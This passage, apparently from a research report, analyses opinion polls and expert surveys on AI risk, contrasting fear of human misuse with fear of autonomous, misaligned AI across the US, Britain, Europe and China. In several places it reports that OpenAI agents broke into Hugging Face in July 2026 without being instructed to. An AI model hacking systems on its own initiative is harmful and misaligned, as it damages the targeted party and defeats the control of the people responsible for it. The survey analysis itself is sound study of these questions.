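A month after the CBS poll, ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos asked Americans about several possible consequences of the growth of AI. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports the share who saw a "high risk" of each:

| Possible consequence | High risk | Democrats / independents / Republicans | Who does the harm, according to the item |
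|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | Majorities of all three | AI, with no human attacker |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% | Majorities of all three | Neither |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% | 68% / 63% / 55% | Neither |
| Increasing economic inequality | 54% | 66% / 57% / 36% | Neither |
| Human extinction | 33% | 40% / 34% / 24% | Neither |

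None of the five items names a human attacker. The hacking item comes closest to the catastrophes that researchers describe, but it could refer to misuse or misalignment. One respondent may think of a criminal gang using an AI tool to break into a bank, while another may think of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July without anyone telling them to. The 73% who see a high risk can't be counted as evidence of worry about either one in particular. The item does show that most people readily accept a description in which AI does the hacking.

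The item on making decisions describes people becoming so dependent on AI advice that they can no longer manage without it. This resembles loss of control, but it could happen even if every AI system obeys people. Two thirds of adults under 50 saw a high risk of such dependence.

Like the labels in Politico's poll, "high risk" could describe how likely an event is or how seriously to take it. The ranking suggests that respondents were thinking mainly of likelihood, since extinction is by far the worst outcome on the list and came last by 21 points. Some people may still have considered the stakes and rated even a small chance as high risk. In a forecasting tournament that Saeri and colleagues cite, participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

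The 33% is close to two other results from the same autumn. In Politico's poll, 37% chose one of the two strongest answers, and in Quinnipiac's, 38% were very concerned about human survival. The three pollsters used different scales, but each found that about a third of Americans were strongly worried. In YouGov's April poll, only 18% were very concerned about extinction. The summer's events may explain part of the difference, but YouGov also asked about AI causing the end of the human race, which is more definite than a potential threat.

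The partisan gap varies with the risk. Democrats were 30 points more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of inequality, 16 points more likely to see a high risk of extinction, and 13 points more likely to see a high risk to people's ability to make decisions. The gap is unsurprisingly widest on inequality, which divided the parties long before AI did.

About as many Americans saw a "big chance" of AI making everyday tasks easier (34%) as saw a high risk of extinction (33%), even though chatbots already make everyday tasks easier. Some people who dislike AI probably marked down its benefits and marked up its risks. If so, each item partly measures a general attitude to AI, and the order of the risks is more informative than any single percentage.

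### Biological weapons and AI with goals of its own

One of the main misuse catastrophes researchers consider is a pathogen built with AI's help. A poll question about hacking is a poor substitute for one about such a pathogen, because many people have had an account hacked or know someone who has, while very few have experienced a biological attack. Most people would also find it hard to judge how much AI adds to what a trained microbiologist can already do.

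A pollster would also need to separate fear of the weapon from fear of AI's part in making it. If 70% said they were worried about terrorists using AI to make a virus, perhaps 65% would say the same about terrorists making one by any means. The pollster could measure the difference by asking a random half of the sample about the attack without mentioning AI. This matters because, in YouGov's 2023 list of extinction threats, more Americans were concerned about pandemics in general than about AI.

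An AI system can act on its own without having goals that conflict with human values. It could harm people on its own because of a programming error, because it misunderstood an instruction, or because it did exactly what a careless owner asked. Quinnipiac's question about "autonomous" agents and the CBS finding about models that "act on their own" both describe how an AI system behaves but not its goals. A person could worry about both without believing step A2 of the misalignment argument, that an AI system's goals can differ from the ones its makers intended.

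*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many said this of protecting workers, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. These answers show what people want the government to do, not what they expect or fear. Someone can think human control is very important without worrying much that it will be lost. Still, it tied for first on a list that included the economy and the environment, so few people can consider it trivial.

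A poll can also find strong worry without naming a cause. In Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), 73% said AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Quinnipiac's survival question and ABC's hacking item also produced 73%, but the three results have little in common. Serious harm to society could mean mass unemployment, and a company could fail to prevent such harm by selling to criminals or by building a system it cannot control.

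### How Americans rated these dangers in 2018

In a 2018 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Americans ranked attacks on computer systems above AI as a global risk. *General attitudes toward AI* reports the results. Respondents rated global risks for their likelihood within ten years and for their impact. The survey defined a global risk as an event that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population.

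Respondents ranked cyberattacks among the three most likely risks, along with natural disasters and extreme weather. They rated weapons of mass destruction highest for impact, with an average of 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 4, and on average put the chance of their use at 49%. They rated harmful consequences of AI and of synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms, near the bottom for both likelihood and impact.

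These items do not compare misuse with misalignment, because the ones on cyberattacks and weapons did not mention AI, and the one on AI combined intended with unintended harm. They do show that by 2018 people already considered cyberattacks likely and serious. When a poll adds AI to a question about cyberattacks, respondents are therefore already very worried about the attacks themselves, while they are probably less worried about synthetic biology before AI is added.

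People in the survey also rated a list of AI policy problems for likelihood and importance, including cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and value alignment (making AI systems act in line with human values). They could rate all three as important, which Quinnipiac's respondents could not do with the two dangers they were given.

The percentages from 2018 are less reliable than the ranking. Taken literally, the average answers imply that about eight of the fifteen global risks would happen within a decade, each harming at least a tenth of humanity. The Centre for the Governance of AI suggests that people may have tended towards the middle answer, a 40–60% chance, which would make someone who had no idea appear to think a disaster was about as likely as not.

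AI may have ranked low because Americans thought it posed little danger, or because they expected the danger to be more than ten years away. The centre found some support for the second explanation elsewhere in its survey, where 12% thought that AI able to outperform people at most work would be "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", and another 21% thought it would be bad on balance. But the median respondent put the chance of such AI arriving within ten years at about 54%, so people who expected harm only later must have thought it would come some time after the technology.

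### What 272 experts chose

Experts show a similar preference, by a smaller margin. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read each other's reasons, and can then revise their ratings. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common top concern, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by dangerous capabilities, chosen by 21.6%.

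If all 272 experts named one top concern each, the formula for the gap between two shares gives a margin of error of about 8.2 points, which is larger than the 5.2-point lead. The formula is only a rough guide because the experts were not a random sample, but a second panel chosen in the same way could easily have put dangerous capabilities first.

The experts rated dangerous capabilities and competition between AI developers as the most severe risks, each averaging 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Weapons and cyberattacks came next. If companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities within five years at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). Even with practical safety measures in place, they put the chance above 10% for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri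 and colleagues caution that these numbers summarise what the experts believe and do not measure how often such events occur.

The study's broad definition of catastrophe matters for this comparison. A cyberattack might cause $100 billion in losses without killing anyone, so an expert could expect cyberattacks to cause a catastrophe in this sense while thinking they are very unlikely to cause mass death.

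The 5.2-point lead also doesn't measure how experts divide between misuse and misalignment, because the study uses "dangerous capabilities" to cover harm that could come from misuse, misalignment or accident. Some of the 21.6% may have been thinking partly of misuse, so the experts' preference for misuse could be stronger than the lead suggests. The study doesn't show by how much.

### Why misuse comes first

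Several things could explain the 19-point lead in Quinnipiac's poll, and more than one may be true.

One possible explanation is that human motives are familiar. Some people steal, take revenge and start wars, so step M2 of the misuse argument (that some people will use dangerous abilities) needs little explaining. The idea that an AI system could develop a goal nobody gave it is much stranger. YouGov's 2023 ranking of extinction threats fits this explanation, with nuclear weapons and world war at the top. But people may fear nuclear weapons because they exist and have been used in war, not because they understand the motives of those who control them. People in the 2018 survey also rated natural disasters and extreme weather as highly likely, and these involve no motive. ABC's result fits the explanation poorly too, since 73% saw a high risk in an item that mentioned only AI as the hacker.

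People have also had more experience of misuse. In Yahoo's poll of October 2025, 56% said that AI-made content had fooled them at some point, and the people behind such content often meant to deceive. Hardly anyone has knowingly been harmed by an autonomous agent. Yet when Quinnipiac published its poll, the most prominent recent example was the July break-in at Hugging Face by agents acting on their own. Many Americans were also following news about AI, and Reuters found that 69% had followed reports of AI companies calling for slower development. Misuse still led by 19 points in Quinnipiac's poll. If examples explain the lead, the many small ones from everyday life must influence people more than one large one in the news. Alternatively, the lead may have been wider before the summer, but only an earlier poll with the same question could show that.

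Timing may contribute too. Criminals can misuse existing AI systems, while many people associate runaway AI with much more advanced ones. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, surveyed Americans in the autumn of 2025 and found that they expected superhuman AI to take much longer to arrive than AI at the level of a human expert. Few thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. Quinnipiac's question about humans and agents set no time limit, so people could compare a danger they expect this year with one they expect in 2050, and some will have chosen the nearer one. This explanation was probably weaker after July, when the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that an AI system does not have to be superhuman to cause trouble.

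The simplest explanation is that the first answer covers more. "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" can include fraud, fake videos, surveillance, propaganda and war, as well as biological weapons. "Autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity" suggests a much smaller set of events. Someone who worries mainly about scams aimed at elderly parents would naturally choose the first answer, whether or not they fear a catastrophe. The phrase "to humanity" may have made some people think of larger harms, but it doesn't specify how large the harm must be.

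People who fear runaway AI systems but blame humans for them might also choose the first answer. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and another 29% answered "not so much." A respondent who thinks reckless executives will release a system they can't control might well say that humans are the greater concern. Under researchers' definitions, this is a fear of misalignment, because the executives do not intend the harm.

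The Delphi study fits this last explanation. Its category of weapons and cyberattacks was much narrower than Quinnipiac's first answer, since the study listed false information and the centralisation of power separately, and misuse led by only five points. But the experts also chose from 24 risks instead of two and knew far more about AI, and the second category included some misuse. Any of these differences could have reduced the lead.

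Breadth is probably the largest single cause of the 19-point lead, because it follows from the wording and requires no assumptions about how people think about AI. A pollster could test this cheaply by asking half the sample Quinnipiac's question as it stands and asking the other half to choose between people using AI to kill large numbers of others and an AI system doing the same without anyone telling it to. If the lead shrank sharply in the second group, worry about lesser harms would account for much of the 52%. If it stayed near 19 points, familiar motives and experience would be better explanations.

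## Surveys in which people name or rank their own worries

The polls on extinction, and those that compare human misuse with autonomous agents, all mention AI in the question. Far fewer people pick AI when they have to name a danger themselves or weigh it against other problems. Most Americans gave a worried answer in two polls on extinction in September 2026, but a few months earlier only 6% of voters had put AI among their top two issues. Both kinds of result can be right, because people can have an opinion about something that isn't a priority for them.

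### Naming the likeliest causes of extinction

In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation that advises charities and funders, asked adults in Great Britain to list the three things they thought most likely to wipe out humanity in the next 100 years. The question gave no examples. Climate change came up most often (58%), followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%). Only 9% named AI or robots, about as many as named natural disasters.

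Rethink Priorities used a language model to sort the 1,452 respondents' replies, then checked its work by hand. The choice of categories affects the ranking. Climate change comes first only because war in general has a category separate from nuclear weapons, and 75% of people named war or nuclear weapons. The categories could also hide some worry about AI misuse, because someone who feared that terrorists would design a virus with AI might have written only "bioterrorism", which counts as a man-made pandemic.

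A list of possible answers helps AI. YouGov has asked people in both countries to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. Rethink Priorities gives the British results for 2023, and YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has the American ones, from 1,128 citizens on 14–16 August 2025:

| Cause of extinction | Britain 2024, own words | Britain 2023, from a list | US August 2025, from a list |
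|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% | 55% |
| Climate change | 58% | 38% | 34% |
| Pandemic | 37% | 29% | 26% |
| Asteroid or other cosmic event | 25% | 20% | 22% |
| AI or robots | 9% | 17% | 16% |

These percentages understate the effect of the list, because nine in ten people in the open-ended survey gave three different answers, while those who chose from a list picked about two each. The American percentages, including those for the less popular causes, add up to 208%, so AI received 16 of every 208 choices, or about 8%. AI made up only about 3% of the answers Britons wrote themselves.

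Rethink Priorities suggests two reasons. People may not think of AI until they see it on the list, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, and seeing it on a pollster's list would ease that fear. An earlier American survey by the same organisation offers a weak test of the second explanation. People who hide an embarrassing view may still attribute it to others, so the survey asked respondents to estimate how many other people thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. The average estimate was 18%, twice the 9% who said they thought so themselves. That gap is consistent with some self-censorship, but people may just overestimate how worried others are.

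When people can pick only a few causes, whether they pick AI also depends on what else they fear. In YouGov's American poll, 18% of Republicans chose AI, compared with 12% of Democrats. But a few months later, when YouGov asked about concern over "a technology" ending the human race, Democrats were more worried than Republicans. The likely explanation is climate change, which 56% of Democrats picked and only 12% of Republicans, leaving Republicans with more room for other answers. Given the weighting and the size of the groups, the six-point gap on AI could be due to chance. But Rethink Priorities found the same pattern in Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform UK seldom mentioned climate change and tended to be the most likely to mention AI.

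### Belief without much daily worry

AI's share is even smaller when people must pick a single cause. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults which of several causes was most likely to end humanity. Only 4% chose AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. In the same survey, 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, so at least 18% held that view but thought another cause more likely.

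The survey also asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves and on society. Most (72%) worried a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. The question covers every harm from AI, including lost jobs, so daily worry about extinction alone was presumably lower. YouGov had found that same month that 46% were very or somewhat concerned about extinction from AI, but Rethink Priorities warns against assuming those people are anxious about it every day. The survey did not ask how much people worried about anything else, and the share who worry a lot about pandemics or nuclear war in their daily lives may be just as small.

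### How The Argument's three figures fit together

The best recent evidence comes from a poll that measured belief and priority in the same people. The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. As Jain reports, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% did the first without the second. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

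| | AI among top two issues | AI not among top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| All other voters | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of the voters who expected extinction ranked AI among their top issues (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of all other voters (4 ÷ 73). If the two answers were unrelated, 1.6% of voters would have given both (27% × 6%), only slightly less than the 2% who did.

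Because the published figures are rounded to whole numbers, the share of voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI could be anywhere from about 1% to 3%. Voters who expected extinction may have been anywhere from half to three times as likely as others to rank AI. Either way, roughly nine in ten of them did not rank it. Most of the people who did rank AI did not call extinction likely, and were probably thinking of jobs, electricity bills or their children's schools.

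The poll doesn't support Jain's headline, which describes the 25% as people who "don't care". Each voter could choose only two issues, so someone who would have ranked AI third, behind prices and healthcare, counts the same as someone who would have ranked it last. Asking voters to rank more issues, or to divide 100 points among them, would distinguish these two groups.

Other dangers that people consider deadly also rank low. Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026) reports a July 2026 telephone survey that asked a random sample of 1,200 adults to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. Government and poor leadership came first at 28%. "Advancement of computers/technology", the nearest category to AI, got less than 0.5%. The environment, including climate change, got 1%, and the two categories for war got 5% between them. Yet a year earlier, a third of Americans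 had told YouGov that climate change was among the most likely causes of human extinction, and more than half had said the same of nuclear war. A low ranking therefore doesn't prove that nobody really believes in a danger.

People may leave a danger off a short list and still want something done about it. Early in 2022, YouGov found that only 16% of Britons thought the loss of bees was one of the most likely causes of human extinction, but 72% wanted preparations for it. For nuclear war, the figures were 43% and 79%.

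AI may be rising among people's worries. Gizmodo reports a poll in which it had risen in importance more than any other issue, although it ranked 29th out of 39. But when Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters in June 2026 to name the most important political issue in a few words, AI did not get its own line in the results. The smallest issue that did was climate, at 1%.

### Why people who expect extinction may not rank it

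The belief may be shallow and last little longer than the interview, a possibility critics also raise about YouGov's extinction question. The higher share for AI when it appears on a list is consistent with this. Testing it would require interviewing the same people again. If everyone answered at random, with a 27% chance of saying "likely", only 27% of those who said it in June would say it again in July, whereas 80% or 90% might if the belief were firm.

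Jain favours a different explanation, that voters are sincere but the danger stays theoretical until they see AI affecting their own lives. Two findings support him. In The Argument's poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where people already have the most contact with AI. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, only 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, compared with 22% within fifty, so more than half of those who took the danger seriously apparently expected it to be more than a decade away. The survey also found that daily worry correlated more strongly with general expectations of harm from AI than with expectations of extinction.

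If distance is the reason, a crisis could quickly raise the ranking. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022. A closer precedent is British concern about nuclear war, which 43% of Britons picked as a likely cause of extinction in January 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, YouGov found 61%. However, the question was about likely causes, not political priorities, and not every alarming event has such an effect. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table, the technology category stayed at 1% or less through September 2026, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Few Americans outside the industry would have noticed any harm from that attack.

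A pollster could test this explanation by asking people who expect extinction how soon they expect it. If it is right, those who say "within ten years" should rank AI much higher than those who say "by the end of the century".

Some people may instead think they can do nothing about the risk. Voters asked for their top issues may name problems that a politician could plausibly fix, and fixing inflation is easier to imagine than preventing human extinction. Rethink Priorities similarly suggests that people dwell more on losing a job because they feel they could adapt. But 57% of Britons wanted the government to have contingency plans even for asteroid strikes, which is evidence against a general fatalism. Pollsters could ask people who think extinction is likely whether government could reduce the risk from AI. Better still, they could describe a specific safety law to a random half of these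 people and see whether that half ranks AI higher.

Of the three explanations, distance in time has the most direct support, but the evidence for it is from 2023, and people may now expect extinction sooner. The explanations can also be true together, since a person who thinks extinction is fifty years off has little reason to form a firm view of it or look for a remedy.

### What AI researchers name and what they rate

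AI researchers' answers also vary greatly with the type of question, so unfamiliarity with the subject can't fully explain the public's answers. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) sorted the 3,718 replies by hand in *What are AI researchers worried about?* Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, the category for replies such as "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction". Deliberate harmful use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, and false information and lost jobs also ranked well above existential risk.

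The 3.4% for existential risk depends on how the coders defined their categories. They put worries about keeping AI under control or in line with human values in a separate category, which got 4.0%. Other categories covered advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and people losing their power to act (1.0%). Adding all of these to existential risk gives 12% at most, since one reply could count in up to three categories. Karanam, the survey's main coder, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason, though she still considers such fears a small part of the picture.

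The figure for deliberate harm is uncertain too. The team reported 9.9% for "misuse", by which it meant incorrect or inappropriate use, but one reply in that category describes a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds like deliberate harm. Karanam notes that few researchers said who would misuse AI or how. Many may have had fraud or propaganda in mind, so their replies are poor evidence of worry about a misuse catastrophe.

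In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. One question was about the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%.

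The type of question also affects how much concern about misuse researchers express. In the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers to rate specific dangers, and 73% said that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. In the London survey, where researchers had to come up with a single worry themselves, 10.6% named harmful use of any kind.

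### Why 3% and 5% measure different things

The London survey's 3% and AI Impacts' 5% measure different things, so their closeness doesn't show that the two surveys agree. The 3% is the share of people who raised existential risk as their main worry, while the 5% is the median probability given by researchers.

The share of researchers who name extinction as their main worry can rise while the median probability they give it falls. If 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% and worry most about false information, the median is 5% and the share is zero. If 40 of them instead put the chance at 50% and name extinction as their main worry, while the other 60 put it at 1%, the share rises to 40% and the median falls to 1%.

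In the AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. That is more than ten times the share who raised existential risk in London. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can see a 10% chance of eventual catastrophe and be more troubled by the false information already in circulation.

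In another Rethink Priorities survey, Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. But only 4% had picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction.

The two research teams disagree about which question to ask. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. They also point out that the organisation behind the earlier survey focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that its invitation did not mention risk, and that researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that the result did not come from researchers who were already strongly worried about AI. AI Impacts also criticises the London survey's response rate, which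 it puts at 4%, against 15% for its own. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 responses they analysed are 4.3% of the 99,516 invitations.

A harder problem for AI Impacts is that estimates of such small probabilities depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower after seeing example odds for other rare events. AI Impacts doubts that its respondents wrote 5% when they meant something far smaller, since they could have entered 0% or 1%, and many gave 10% or more.

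However, its own survey produced inconsistent estimates. A separate random group of researchers estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment. Their median was 10%, twice the figure for AI advances in general, even though loss of control is only one way those advances could cause such an outcome. The estimate seems to have been higher because naming a specific cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

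Both surveys are more than two years old, and a newer one covers a much less severe event. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in May and June 2026 the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. People with strong forecasting records put it at 70%. An event of that size is far short of extinction, so these figures don't show that experts have become more worried since 2023, only that the median probability can be high for a disaster that few people would name as their main worry.

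## Surveys outside the United States

Britons answer questions about AI and extinction much as Americans do. Evidence from other countries is far scarcer because the large international surveys mostly ask how people feel about AI in general. None of the surveys below repeats Quinnipiac's forced choice, so they can't show whether people elsewhere also name misuse as the greater worry.

### Britain

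In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of UK adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, with 29% very concerned and 45% somewhat concerned. Another 20% had little or no concern. The AI Policy Institute asked American voters a nearly identical question in 2023 and found that 76% were concerned, and Quinnipiac found 73% with a similar question in September 2026. The dates and answer options differ, so the close match is partly coincidence. Still, about three quarters of people in both countries express concern when asked whether AI "could" be a "threat".

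Britons and Americans are also about equally likely to choose AI when asked to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list (17% and 16%). The British figure was much lower before chatbots became popular, at 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022 (YouGov, 2023). It rose to 17% over the next 15 months, while the share of Britons who expected an extinction event in their own lifetime stayed at about one in ten.

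Britons' support for government contingency plans against AI grew from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023. YouGov published these figures soon after senior people in the field had compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and news of that comparison may explain part of the jump. Even then, only 17% of Britons said their first thoughts about AI were of an apocalypse, while 52% thought of everyday matters such as jobs.

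The largest British sample comes from the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), which wrote to randomly chosen addresses and got usable answers from 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026. Respondents could tick any number of concerns about AI, including "AI evolving to the point that it cannot be controlled". The six most common concerns ranged from inaccurate information, at 74%, to harm to people's ability to think creatively or critically, at 57%. Loss of control was not among them, so presumably no more than 57% ticked it.

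The same list barely covered deliberate harm. People could tick deepfakes, as 62% did, or a broad item on "privacy and security", but the list did not mention weapons or terrorism. Anyone worried about an AI-aided biological attack had to write that in under "something else". The list of benefits did include help in detecting threats to computer systems. Britain's statistics office, ONS (2026), asked a little more directly about misuse in June 2026, when 63% of adults said AI could increase their chances of experiencing cybercrime, but the question did not measure concern about mass harm.

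Some British survey questions combine misuse and misalignment. On 25 September 2026, YouGov (2026) asked how confident people were that AI companies could "control their models and prevent them from being used to hack confidential data". Someone who trusts the companies to control their models, but not to keep criminals from using them, cannot answer this question accurately.

### Seismic's survey of five countries

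The Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Seismic is a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of AI and encourage people to act, so it has an interest in finding that the public is concerned.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that more people worried about AI replacing human relationships (60%) than about AI causing mass unemployment (57%). Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Even so, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. American polls also find that people worry about AI but give it lower priority than other problems.

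Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, cite the survey as one of several in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. They also cite it as evidence that the public considers catastrophic risks from AI unlikely. The same person can be concerned about a risk and consider it unlikely. If Seismic's own figure is close to 60%, about as many people worry about losing control of AI as about losing relationships or jobs to it. Any difference between these worries would then be in how much they matter to people, which a count of worried people doesn't measure.

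The public may also understand "loss of control" differently than researchers do. In Seismic's focus groups, some participants saw AI as part of a wider story about losing control, but they talked about exploitation and rich people making money. They were describing their own lack of power over the economy, and that lack of power could grow even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

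Worry about AI in war is also hard to classify as concern about misuse or misalignment. Seismic sorted its respondents into 20 groups by their attitudes, and 57% of one fairly affluent group, the "World Guardians", were worried about AI making decisions in warfare. An army that lets AI choose targets intends harm, but people may mostly fear that the system will choose the wrong targets.

Seismic's combined figures for five countries may not describe any one of them well. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, a study of nine countries, found a consistent divide in how people judge AI's effects, and the five countries fall on both sides of it. Averaging five equal samples also gives Poland the same weight as the United States, which has about nine times the population.

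### Hopes for biosecurity and fears of biological attack

People in the five countries expected AI's best effects over the next five years to be in biosecurity and pandemic prevention. This is surprising, because Seismic summed up its survey by saying that people expect AI to make almost everything they care about worse. If people think of AI mainly as a defence against disease, it may never have occurred to them that AI could give dangerous biological abilities to people who lacked them (step M1 of the misuse argument). A pollster who asks about an AI-aided biological attack may then be introducing the idea.

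The respondents also ranked biosecurity and pandemics as the least pressing of the problems they were shown, apart from AI. Yet in YouGov's 2023 British survey, 29% picked pandemics as a likely cause of extinction and 87% wanted the government to have plans for them. People apparently see pandemics as a serious future danger but not as a pressing problem today.

People can, without contradiction, hope that AI will advance biology and fear that it will be used in an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that AI saves 100,000 lives a year through better vaccines and earlier warnings, but also adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills 50 million people. The expected loss from attacks is 50,000 lives a year, so on average AI saves more lives than it takes. The attack would still be one of the worst disasters in history. Specialists also hold both views. The Nuclear Threat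 Initiative's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* describes "immense promise" and "unprecedented risks" in AI for biology, and recommends using AI to prepare for pandemics while building safeguards against its misuse.

The two views conflict only if someone thinks attacks are likely or deadly enough to outweigh the benefits, and Seismic's result suggests that few people think so. But many respondents may not have considered attacks at all, because "pandemic prevention" sounds positive and, after Covid, probably brings vaccines to mind. Respondents expected a similar improvement in healthcare, which suggests that they were thinking about medicine in both cases. Higher earners were especially hopeful about biosecurity, but they are more optimistic about AI in general, so their answers may not reflect knowledge of biology.

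The finding is therefore weak evidence that the public has considered AI-aided attacks and dismissed them. A pollster could test this by asking half of a sample how AI will affect the danger from natural outbreaks, and the other half how it will affect the danger from deliberate ones.

### China

Chinese respondents are among the most hopeful about AI. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. The question didn't include any specific dangers, so the answers don't show what Chinese people think about misuse or misalignment.

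*Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* asked students directly about extinction, and they ranked misaligned AI as the least likely of the causes listed. The apparent difference from Britain and the United States depends heavily on the length of the list. In YouGov's surveys, people in both countries chose AI less often than nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids. If YouGov had listed only those four causes and AI, AI would have come last there too. "Misaligned AI" is also narrower than YouGov's "robots/artificial intelligence", which could also include misuse.

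Students at elite universities do not represent the Chinese public well, because they know more about AI than most people and many of them can expect to gain from it.

### Why the countries are hard to compare

The table separates the main kinds of question. Figures in the same column are roughly comparable, but figures in different columns are not.

| Who answered | How concerned they were | AI as a cause of extinction | AI compared with other issues |
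|---|---|---|---|
| United States, for comparison | 73% that future AI could threaten human survival (2026) | 16% picked AI among up to three causes (2025) | 6% of voters put AI in their top two (2026) |
| Britain | 75% that AI could eventually threaten humanity (2025) | 17% picked AI among up to three causes (2023) | – |
| US, UK, France, Germany and Poland combined | Around 60% about loss of control (2025) | – | Below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment (2025) |
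| Elite students in China | – | Misaligned AI ranked lowest | – |
| 15 countries combined | – | – | Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns (2026) |

The last row comes from a survey of more than 18,000 people by Public First, the company that also ran Politico's poll. GZERO Media (2026) reports that AI development ranked ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. The sharp difference from Seismic's result a year earlier may reflect differences between the surveys. Public First asked about the next five years, while Seismic asked about problems today, and Public First surveyed ten countries that Seismic did not, including India, Nigeria and Vietnam. Someone who lists "AI development" as a concern may also be worried that their country is falling behind.

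Translation adds another difficulty. The student survey reused many questions from Western surveys in translation, which is better than writing new ones because the answers can be compared. But some key words have no exact equivalent. German *Sicherheit* and Chinese *anquan* each mean both "safety" and "security". People asked about AI safety in either language could think of a system that harms people by itself or one that criminals have broken into, which is close to the difference between misalignment and misuse. German *Biosicherheit* (biosecurity) similarly covers both laboratory accidents and deliberate release.

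Pollsters also reach people in different ways. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States, by telephone in 13 countries, including Canada, Japan and Poland, and face to face in others, including Brazil, India and Indonesia. People tend to be more agreeable to an interviewer at their door than on a web form. The countries surveyed by telephone are mostly richer, so the effect of the method is hard to separate from that of wealth. Online panels avoid the interviewer's influence but miss people without internet access, who are a large part of the population in some poorer countries.

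### Hopeful countries with specific fears

Public opinion in a country can be favorable to AI overall even if many people there fear a particular danger. Respondents asked whether AI is more beneficial than harmful have to weigh all its effects together. A Chinese engineer who expects AI to improve her hospital, her salary and her city can call it beneficial and still think that a future system might escape control. The elite students were similarly optimistic about AI, but 85% wanted the government to regulate it and only 6% did not.

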